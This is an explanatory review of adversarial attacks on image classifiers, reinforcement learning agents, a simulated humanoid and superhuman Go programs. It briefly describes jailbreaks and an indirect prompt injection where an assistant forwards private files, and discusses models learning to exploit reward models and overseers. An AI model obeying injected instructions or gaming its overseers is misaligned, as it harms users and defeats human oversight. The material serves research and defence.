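# Adversarial robustness of deployed AI systems: language models, reinforcement learning agents and autonomous vehicles

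## Adversarial inputs, threat models and why they are a safety problem

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep working correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. These adversarial inputs differ from rare or noisy ones, such as images from a fogged camera lens, because they are deliberate and the attacker can adapt them. A person who puts stickers on a stop sign so that a car misreads it can try other stickers if the first set fails. Researchers first studied the problem at length in image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. It also affects game-playing programs, robot controllers, driving systems, chatbots, and software agents that read email or browse the web for a user.

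No system is robust against every attack, so a claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers set by training. One with gray-box access can run the model on any input but cannot see the weights, and one with black-box access sees only the outputs of the deployed system. Definitions of these terms vary slightly between papers. Hiding the weights gives only limited protection because attacks often transfer, meaning that an attack built against one model also works on another that the attacker has never used.

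### The attacker's problem

Write x for the input, y for the correct answer and θ for the weights. The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker may add a change δ to the input, and the perturbation set S contains every change that the threat model allows. The attacker wants the change that does the most damage:

max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

For images, S is usually an ℓ∞ ball, the set of images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small amount ε. A common choice is ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

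A linear classifier shows why such small changes can matter. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. Suppose the picture has 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker brightens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens every other pixel by the same amount. This is less than three brightness steps, which nobody will see. Each change adds only 0.0001 to the total, but all 10,000 together raise it by 1. A picture that scored −0.6, a fairly clear "no", now scores +0.4 and is classified as "yes".

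Random changes of the same size barely affect the score. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel's value goes up or down, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.01, a hundredth of the change the attacker achieved.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that the worst shift in a linear model's output is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For weights of a given average size, this shift grows with the number of input coordinates. They argued that deep networks share this weakness because engineers design them to behave nearly linearly, which makes them easier to train. In a deep network, the gradient of the loss replaces the weights in giving the direction in which to change each pixel. Their fast gradient sign method changes every pixel at once by ε in that direction.

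### From image classifiers to a standard defence

Before this explanation was proposed, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had already described the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a correctly classified picture to a chosen wrong category, and found a barely visible one for every picture they tried, in every network they studied. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a classifier still got 51% right after they added random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits. Deliberately chosen changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to 0%. Some of the altered digits also fooled other networks, including ones trained on entirely separate data, though the share varied widely. Digits altered to fool one small multi-layer network caused 20.3% errors in another, while digits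 altered to fool the second caused 6.6% errors in the first.

An obvious defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks made against it. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST with their one-step method, and the share of attacked digits their network misclassified fell from 89.4%, with high confidence in the wrong answers, to 17.9%. As a control, they also trained networks on digits with random noise of the same size, which gave almost no protection. Those networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked digits.

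Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described above, and the outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding weights for which even the worst allowed change does little harm. If the inner maximum is small for an input, no attack in S succeeds on it. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network by following gradients. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps that increase the loss and, whenever a step leaves S, moves the input back to the nearest allowed point. Starting from 100,000 random points around a picture, they kept arriving at nearly the same loss, and they conjectured that no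 attacker who relies on gradients would do much better. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, was 46% accurate under the strongest attacks they ran.

That was a modest figure, and researchers soon claimed higher ones for other defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking. Gradient-based attacks need a usable gradient to find adversarial inputs. Masking flattens or scrambles the gradient but leaves all of those inputs in place, so the attacks fail and the defence appears highly robust when evaluated.

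Some defences use a step that has no gradient to clean up a picture before an ordinary classifier sees it. Because the cleaned picture looks much like the original, Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning step as normal but treated it as if it changed nothing when they computed the gradient. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack to work. Against defences that altered the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack.

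An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence, as these were. The papers behind the nine defences had already claimed resistance to adaptive attacks, so a defence that survives one may only have faced a weak attack. Athalye and colleagues listed symptoms of a masked gradient. Black-box attacks may beat white-box ones, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more. An attack with no limit on the size of the change may also fail on some pictures, even though the attacker could simply replace the picture. They also noted that the field is hard because one working attack refutes a defence, while its defender has to show that no attack works. Most published results therefore concern empirical robustness, which is resistance to the attacks tried so far. Only a certificate, a mathematical proof covering every input in a stated set S, goes further. Researchers who retested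 twelve defences for language models years later found much the same problems.

### Where the image benchmarks stand

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, guards against weak evaluations by testing every model against the same strong set of four attacks. A normally trained CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard has 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under attack. The best defended models are far more accurate under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 defended models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model on each of three standard datasets; CIFAR-100 has 100 categories and ImageNet has 1,000.

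| Dataset and largest change per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Same model, clean pictures | Best ordinary model, clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

Robust models are less accurate even when nobody attacks them. Part of the gap between the last two columns comes from comparing different network designs, but when Bunzel matched designs, often only approximately, the average loss was still between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The newest defended model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. No later entry has beaten these numbers, possibly because progress stalled or because researchers moved on to other problems.

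In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined whether more computing power would close the gap. They trained CIFAR-10 models of many sizes on varying amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results. In these curves, accuracy under attack rises slowly and levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance with the methods of the time would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. The researchers also showed attacked pictures to people in a small study and estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90% too. About a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer looked like what their label said, so some of the missing accuracy is due to flaws in the benchmark. Even for thumbnails, where researchers have studied S longest, it includes some changes that matter,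 although it is supposed to exclude them.

### What changes outside image classification

The small box around a picture is mathematically convenient, but few real attackers have any reason to stay inside it. They can rotate the picture, cover part of it with a conspicuous patch, or search for a natural photograph that confuses the model. Training on one kind of change gives only limited protection against others. In a board game, the attacker can make any legal move and may use an adversarial policy, which is an agent trained to make one particular opponent fail by acting in the same environment. Text has no natural ε, since adding a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Attackers can also type anything, so the perturbation set is often every possible string.

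A robot or driving system makes a series of decisions, whereas a classifier answers once. Each action changes what the system sees next, and the attacker cares about the total damage over the whole episode. One wrong reading may set off a chain of bad decisions or be corrected by the next camera frame, depending on the system around the model. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (Radanliev, Santos and Maple, 2026) extends the threat model from perception through reasoning to action, and concludes that no single defence covers all of these layers. For the more autonomous kinds of agent, this is a conceptual risk assessment because measurements are scarce.

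Attacks on cars and robots have to survive the physical world as well. A sticker must work at different distances and angles and in changing light, so the attacker has to find one that does damage on average over all these conditions:

max over δ in S of the average over t of L(θ, t(x + δ), y)

Here t stands for one combination of angle, distance and lighting. Athalye and colleagues used the same averaging method against randomised defences. Physical attackers usually cannot change every pixel the camera records, which makes their task harder than that of an attacker in the benchmark, but the sticker can be visible.

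Text can also contain instructions. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of any document it reads as one stream of text, and it has learned to follow instructions that appear in that stream. This makes possible two attacks that are easy to confuse.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, who might, for example, get help with a weapon by disguising the request as a scene from a novel. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain, so the attacker does not need a new one for each request.

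In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent acts against its user. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, one message contains a hidden instruction to forward private files, and the assistant forwards them. The attacker never interacts with the assistant directly and does not need an account with the company that runs it.

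The difference matters for defence. A jailbreak usually aims at output that is harmful whoever asks for it, so a filter can look for that output. Forwarding a file, however, is an ordinary task for an assistant. It is harmful in the example because of who asked, and the wording of the request may not reveal that.

### The argument that this is a safety problem

An embarrassing error on a benchmark is some distance from a danger. The argument that connects them has three premises:

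1. Good average performance does not bound performance on the worst input.
2. Deployed systems meet people who search for the worst input.
3. Training one model against another can itself become a search for the worst input.

If these hold, a high score on ordinary tests is poor evidence of how a system will behave once a person or a training process optimises against it. The amount of harm depends on what the system controls.

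Few people dispute that a model with high average accuracy can still be vulnerable to adversarial inputs. A test set samples the inputs that normally occur, while adversarial inputs lie in what Szegedy and colleagues called "pockets", regions so improbable that random sampling rarely reaches them. A model can therefore misclassify a slightly altered version of every test image without lowering its test score. For example, the RobustBench entry with 94.78% accuracy on clean images has 0% accuracy under attack.

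Whether people will search for inputs that make a system fail is an empirical question, and the answer varies from system to system. An attacker gains little by fooling a program that sorts holiday photographs, but could gain much more by fooling an assistant with access to a bank account. Repeated attempts also make an attack much more likely to succeed. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of working, the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success after 100 attempts and about a 95% chance after 300. The attack success rate can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targets that are eventually compromised, and the two can differ greatly for the same attack.

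The claim about training comes from *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI. In one common way of training language models, people judge sample answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the main model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This resembles an attack because in both cases an optimiser searches for inputs that push a learned function to an extreme. Here S is everything the main model can write. If the reward model gives high scores to some kinds of bad answer, training will tend to find them. FAR.AI points out that the "adversary" may be just the algorithm that updates the weights, so no ill intent is needed.

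There is evidence that models can learn to exploit their overseers during training. Reward models have given high scores to gibberish, and engineers commonly add a penalty that keeps the main model close to where it started. In another case, training based on human judgement produced a system that only appeared to grasp an object. FAR.AI rates the risk as high for methods in which the overseeing model supplies the training signal and low to medium for imitation learning, where the main model copies demonstrations, though it calls these ratings subjective. Its main worry is that people will later rely on such overseers to check systems whose work they can no longer judge, because a main model that had learned to exploit its overseer would pass the checks.

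The examples show that optimisation finds errors in learned judges. People noticed these failures, so the claim that optimisation will find errors no human catches is an extrapolation, though not a far-fetched one. Once people notice a failure, they can retrain the reward model, which FAR.AI accepts as a real advantage if the correction comes in time. The penalty also works tolerably well.

The strongest objection to this argument is that robustness may improve on its own as systems become more capable. Most adversarial failures look like incompetence. A classifier that mislabels a horse because of a faint pattern has evidently not learned what a horse is, and a better one might. FAR.AI acknowledges that pre-training on large general datasets makes image classifiers more robust, but it also points to the apparent trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and to the superhuman Go programs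 that lost to adversarial policies. Attackers will also have better AI. Cryptography gives some reason for hope, since codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for decades before designers produced ciphers that have so far resisted attack.

In 2023 FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy), a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. It used a low bar for "solved", requiring only that attackers cannot in practice cause a catastrophe. These are guesses, but *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also contains a test that does not depend on them, which is to compare how fast robustness and ordinary ability improve as models grow. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap widens and growth alone will not close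 it. The robustness curve that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted on CIFAR-10 is discouragingly flat. But CIFAR-10 consists of tiny images, so the curve may be a poor guide to systems that plan, drive or follow instructions.

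## Simulated robots and other control agents

A reinforcement learning policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to an action. Training adjusts the policy by trial and error so that the agent collects as much reward as possible over an episode, such as one game or one walk across a room.

*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the actual condition of the environment (the state) from what the agent's sensors report about it (the observation). An attacker can falsify the observation, take away some of the agent's actions, or control another agent in the same environment. These attacks need different kinds of access. To falsify a robot's sensor readings, an attacker has to get into its software or tamper with its sensors, but a player in a football match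 can behave oddly in front of the goalkeeper without doing either.

### False observations

The first attacks of this kind were adapted from image classification. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the fast gradient sign method to agents that played four Atari games from the screen image and had been trained with one of three algorithms. A game frame has no correct label, so they assumed that the policy's preferred action was correct and altered the frame to steer the policy away from it. In many cases, changing each pixel by 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the agent's score by half or more. That is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image, so rounding removes the change when the frame is saved in that format. The attacker must therefore alter the pixel values on their way into the network,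 since no object held up to a camera could produce such a change.

Larger changes to a few pixels did even more damage. In Pong, one such attack added a fake ball below the real one. The attacks also transferred between policies for the same game, and in most games they still did significant damage when the two policies came from different training algorithms. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017) found that adversarial changes were about ten times as effective as random noise.

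This approach treats each frame as a separate picture to misclassify and leaves out the passage of time. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) included time by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of such tasks. In that process, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward R, and moves to a next state s′ whose probability depends only on s and a. The state-adversarial version adds an attacker who shows the agent a false state ŝ, chosen from a perturbation set B(s) of states close to s. The agent acts as if it were in ŝ, but the next state still depends on the true state s and the action taken. For example, a false GPS reading does not change a car's position, but it may cause the car to steer into a wall.

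For a fixed policy, the reward that the agent can still expect under the strongest attack satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of the average over a and s′ of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

The agent draws a from its policy as though it were in ŝ, and s′ follows from the true s. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because V(s′) appears on the right, the strongest attacker may choose an error that does no immediate harm but leads to a worse state later, rather than the most immediately harmful error at each step. Suppose a walking robot misjudges its tilt by a degree. Its next step may be reasonable but leaves it leaning a little further. The next misreading adds to that, and after twenty steps there may be no action left that prevents a fall.

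Zhang and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the damage. The agent loses at most α times the largest change in its action probabilities that any allowed false state can cause, where

α = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1−γ)² ] × (largest possible reward in one step)

The factor before the reward is 182 when γ = 0.9 (the agent looks roughly ten steps ahead) and 19,802 when γ = 0.99 (roughly a hundred steps). Looking ten times further ahead therefore raises the limit about a hundredfold. The limit is loose, though. When γ = 0.99, no agent can lose more than 200 times the largest reward, so the formula is informative only if the attacker can shift the action probabilities by no more than about 1%.

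Under this model, predictability can be a weakness. In a toy task with three states, an attacker cut the normally optimal policy's reward to zero by making the agent mistake one state for another. An agent that acted at random still received some reward, because its behaviour did not depend on what it observed. In some tasks, no policy based only on the current observation is best in every state.

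### Attackers that learn

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) treats finding the strongest attacker as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Once the agent's policy is frozen, the agent is part of the attacker's environment. The attacker's action is the false state to show the agent, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Standard algorithms can therefore train the attacker without the agent's weights or gradients. In a small problem, the solution is the worst possible attack, but when the attacker is a neural network, a stronger one may exist.

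In one small example, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid with some traps. The agent used a table instead of a neural network, so it had no perception errors to exploit, and it reached the goal easily when nothing interfered. An attacker who could misreport its position by one square made it walk into a trap repeatedly. Because the agent had no network, making a network less sensitive could not have fixed this weakness. A policy that took past observations and actions into account coped with the same attacker.

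The learned attacker made two simulated walking robots run backwards. An earlier strong attack had left them nearly motionless, with less than a tenth of their usual reward.

Training on attacked observations, the obvious defence, worked poorly in the 2020 experiments. A standard agent for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, earned a reward of about 3,168 without interference and 733 under the best attack. Zhang and colleagues then trained agents with attacks on half of the steps, and these earned only 174 even without an attack. A better method was to penalise, during training, the largest change in the agent's action that any state in B(s) can cause. With this penalty, the Hopper agent earned 3,523 undisturbed and 1,403 under attack, and a simulated humanoid earned 6,624 undisturbed and 6,074 under attack.

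Weak attacks can make these agents look more robust than they are, as they did with the image defences. The standard agent for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, received a reward of 4,589 under an older attack, which was almost its normal reward, but 914 under a stronger attack that Zhang and colleagues designed.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, examined the same problem for learned attackers, which are weak if their own training settings, such as the learning rate, are poorly chosen. They trained one type of attacker with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defences and identified the strongest 5% for each defence. These top combinations overlapped little between defences. Someone who tunes an attacker against one defence and reuses it on another is therefore likely to overestimate the second defence's robustness.

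For their main comparison, they ran 2,328 learned attackers of three types against each agent. Earlier work had typically used 30 to 200. The table gives reward without interference, then reward under the most damaging attacker.

| Defence | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg, the penalty from 2020 | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| Radial, which minimises a bound on the training loss under attack | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
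| SA-ATLA, training against the learned attacker from 2021 | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| PA-ATLA, the same with a more efficient attacker | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL, which trains an extra network to estimate worst-case reward | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| Advis, which estimates it from data already collected | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

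Several agents that score highly when undisturbed lose nearly all of their score under attack. Walker2d agents trained with the 2020 penalty scored 2,468 under attack in the original tests, but 401 in the tests by Andam and colleagues. Andam and colleagues retrained the agents in a newer version of the simulator, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but their larger pool of attackers probably explains part of the difference. They also report that a coding error in the 2020 software had spread to all the later codebases, because each group built on the previous one's code.

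Advis, the researchers' own method, comes out best in every column, but its lead over Radial on HalfCheetah is tiny. The researchers also chose the defences' training settings by testing candidates against the full set of learned attackers, which probably makes all six defences look more robust than they are. Average reward can hide serious weaknesses. When the researchers ranked five agents by mean or median reward over 432 attackers, first place went to an agent whose reward fell to almost nothing against some of them. A real attacker would use one of those. Ruling out an even stronger attacker would require a certified lower bound on reward.

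### Opponents that win by lying down

Few attackers can change what another agent sees, so in *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) allowed the attacker only to control an opponent in the same environment. The victims were simulated robots that had learned two-player games through self-play, practising against earlier versions of their opponents for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. The victim's policy was fixed during the attack training, which made it an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of what the victims had needed, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

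In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while a blocker controlled by an adversarial policy won 86%. The adversarial blocker fell to the ground and stayed there in contorted positions, and the runner toppled over without being touched.

Any strange behaviour might have this effect on an agent that has only played competent opponents. Gleave and colleagues tested this by pitting the runner against a blocker that moved at random and one that did not move, and each won less than 1% of games. But in a penalty shoot-out, random and motionless opponents won 30% to 50% of the time, so strange behaviour alone was already a serious problem in that game.

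In their most informative control, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to the blocker's position by replacing that input with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner did worse against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%, but it won 99% of games against the adversarial policy. The adversarial policy had therefore been winning through what the runner saw, rather than by obstructing it.

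The attack did not always work in sumo wrestling, where a player who falls loses. The adversarial policy could not win by lying down, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two others, the attacker won 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. The attacker did even worse in sumo with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because it controls fewer of the numbers that the victim observes, 15 instead of 24. This explanation is consistent with the linear classifier, where many small changes add up, but four-legged robots are also harder to knock over, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

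Retraining the runner against its adversary cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%. A runner retrained only against the adversary lost its ability to play normal opponents, and one retrained against both became somewhat worse at the normal game. Gleave and colleagues then ran the attack again on the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first had, but they did so by lying down where the runner would trip over them. This may count as progress, since tripping an opponent is a recognisable way to win. Researchers later used superhuman Go programs to study whether enough rounds of retraining would eventually leave nothing to exploit.

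### Taking actions away

A broken motor or a withdrawn software permission leaves an agent with fewer actions than it had in training. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, studied an attacker who chooses which actions to remove. The attacker sees the victim's situation, including its private cards in the poker games, and removes one legal action before the victim chooses, always leaving at least one.

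In the largest game, a simplified poker with 5,531 distinct situations for the victim, the victim's average result per hand was −0.09 with all actions available, −0.63 when actions were removed at random and −3.00 when the removals were learned. Kujur describes this as 4.8 times the damage of random removal. In a stricter comparison on a much smaller version of the game, random removals affected the same number of situations as learned ones, and the ratio was 2.2. In a chase on a five-by-five grid, permanently removing "up" did no harm because the prey took another route, while removals that depended on its position lowered the average reward from +0.70 to −0.58.

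Training with randomly missing actions helped a little at best. The victims also failed to recover when they kept training under the attack, but the opponent kept learning too and could exploit their forced moves. When Kujur removed actions only after training, which is closer to the situation of a deployed agent with frozen weights, the loss was far smaller, at −0.58 per hand compared with −2.65 when training continued.

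The games are also very small, with at most five actions each. The smallest poker game has only two, so removing one forces the player's move. In that game, the learned attacker clearly outperformed random removal when it could interfere in one or two of the six situations, but random removal did more damage when they could interfere in four.

### Programs that attack a simulated humanoid

Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, combined false sensor readings with interference in a robot's motor commands. The robot, a simulated version of the commercial humanoid Unitree G1, had to walk three metres over flat ground. Coding agents, which are language models that write and test software, produced programs to disrupt the walk and programs to protect it. After each of eight rounds, each side saw the other's code and the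 results, then revised its own code. The researchers assumed that the attackers already had access to the messaging software that connects the robot's parts.

The robot completed all 16 walks without an attack, half of them with the defence running. Of 40 attacks on the undefended robot, 30 stopped it from reaching the goal. Benaharon and colleagues then ran each of those 30 three times against the current defence, and the robot reached the goal in 11 of 90 trials. The other ten attacks had not stopped the undefended robot, but with the defence on, it reached the goal in only 14 of 30 trials. They ran each attack only once without the defence, so some of the ten may have failed by luck. But the defence may also have turned harmless interference into a failure, because it could itself send commands and reject sensor data.

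The rounds show why a fixed check on sensor data is hard to get right. An early defence rejected tilt readings above about 20 degrees. An attacker then supplied a false tilt that grew slowly, so its early values passed the check, and the robot fell. The defender lowered the limit to about 13 degrees, after which the robot completed two of three walks. Later attackers falsified the robot's position and its progress towards the goal instead of its tilt, again staying just inside the limits. This was one run of eight rounds on one very easy task, so it is weak evidence of how often such attacks would work on other robots.

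### How far the simulations carry over

All the experiments described here took place in games or physics simulators, which favour the attacker. An attacker can freely practise for millions of steps, restart after every failure, and control every number that the victim receives. The robots also use very small neural networks. The agents that Andam and colleagues attacked have two layers of 64 units, and it is unclear whether the results hold for the much larger networks that can now control machines.

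Physical tests would provide stronger evidence than simulations. Zhang and colleagues cite a real-world experiment in which Gu and others ran a two-player adversarial learning game, but it concerned an opponent's actions and did not alter the agent's observations. Huang and colleagues suggested that paint on a road might confuse a car's lane-following policy, but did not test this.

Some of the assumptions are fairly realistic. Gleave and colleagues point out that engineers normally test a safety-critical policy and then freeze it, which gives a learned attacker the fixed victim it needs. An attacker could also plausibly gain access to a robot's internal messages. Benaharon and colleagues cite a vulnerability in the Unitree Go2 robot dog, published in February 2026. The robot's programming interface required no authentication, so an attacker on a nearby network could install code. Real sensors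 are also noisy, so a policy that fails when its readings are slightly off may have trouble outside the laboratory even without an attacker.

The objection is therefore strong against any estimate of how often a physical robot would fail, but weaker against the claim that good average performance can hide severe failures. It does not apply to attacks on game-playing programs, because the attacker practises in the same game in which the program is deployed.

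## Superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked played their games below human level, so a more skilful agent might have resisted. Go programs play far better than any person, so attacking them tests this possibility. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give further reasons why Go should be easy to defend. The attacker can only place a stone or pass, and the program has trained from the start against an opponent that is trying to win. Robustness also need not weaken ordinary play, since a perfect player would be both strong and robust.

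In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points beside a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

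### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019, is the strongest Go program with public code. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a neural network with two main outputs for any board position. The policy gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value estimates each player's chance of winning.

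KataGo then looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search. From the current position, it follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It runs the network there and uses the value to update its estimate for every move along the line. Each such pass is one visit, so visits per move measure how much the program searches. In the standard version of the method, the line continues at each position with the move a that has the highest

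Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, P(a) is the policy's probability for that move, n(a) is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. The search tries a move with a policy probability of 40% at once, but it tries one with 0.1% only after very many visits to the position, or when the favoured moves turn out badly.

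KataGo trains by using this search to play both sides of a game. The policy learns to predict the moves the search favored, and the value learns to predict who won. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

Without search, the network that researchers first attacked plays about as well as one of Europe's hundred best players. With 4,096 search visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human. But more search helps only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. If its evaluation of a position is wrong and stays wrong for the next twenty moves, most visits return the same wrong answer.

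### Practising against a frozen copy

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) used gray-box access to KataGo to train an adversarial policy against it. KataGo's weights stayed fixed during training. The training data included only the adversary's moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

Wang and colleagues also had to change the attacker's tree search. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network because the opponent is a copy of itself. An attacker that did this against KataGo would be planning for the wrong opponent. They therefore sampled a reply from KataGo's policy wherever KataGo was to move in the attacker's search tree. This treats KataGo as if it played without searching. They also built an exact version that simulates KataGo's search, but it multiplies the computation by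 KataGo's number of search visits. The version without the simulated search was good enough for the main attack.

An attacker that starts with random weights would lose almost every game against a superhuman program and learn little. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained the attacker against early versions of KataGo, whose developers have released its entire training history, and moved to a stronger version whenever the attacker won often enough. Once they reached the strongest network, they gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

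The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computing power. It got KataGo to pass too early and then passed as well, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules, which were designed for computers, KataGo got no points for an area it dominated because some of the attacker's stones were still there. Human players would normally agree that such stones are dead and remove them, so this win looks rather like a technicality. Wang and colleagues patched KataGo with a rule that forbids it to pass while passing could still change the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games it played.

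### The cyclic attack

The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and got a different attack, which does not depend on the scoring rules. Their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, outlines the attack. The attacker places a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a closed ring of stones. The attacker then builds a second wall around the ring.

The ring now lies between two enemy groups, and the outcome depends on whether the ring or the small group inside it runs out of liberties first. KataGo's network evaluates this race incorrectly. For much of the game KataGo could save the ring in any of several ways, but it plays elsewhere while the attacker fills the liberties one by one. The attacker then captures the whole ring at once, which frees the inner group and wins the game. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game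 and often collapses only one move before the capture.

The attacker, which used 600 visits per move itself, had these results:

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

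More search therefore helps KataGo, but only slowly. It still lost most games after its search increased more than two thousandfold, from 4,096 to 10 million visits per move. Because only 50 games were played, the true value of the 72% loss rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. Searching 10 million visits also takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, which is too slow for most purposes.

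Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. That is a lot of computation, but others could reuse the trained attacker. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the attacker's search was still predicting KataGo's replies, so it constantly mispredicted the other programs' moves.

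People were much better at transferring the attack to other programs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the game records and learned to build the ring without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the ring against several more programs, including the closed-source FineArt.

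### A circle of wins

The attacker beats KataGo 97% of the time, but not because it is better at Go overall. When Wang and colleagues had people play against it, even amateurs won, and KataGo beats amateurs.

A single scale of strength cannot describe these results. On the Elo scale, which rates each player with one number, the attacker's 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. If KataGo is at least 1,000 points above an amateur, which is a cautious assumption, the attacker should be at least 1,620 points above that amateur and lose at most about one game in 11,000. In fact, it routinely loses. Its wins against KataGo must therefore come from something particular to KataGo and similar programs. This circle, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateur and the amateur beats the attacker, is also a useful criterion for calling something an attack,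 because training a Go player for longer to make it better would not produce it.

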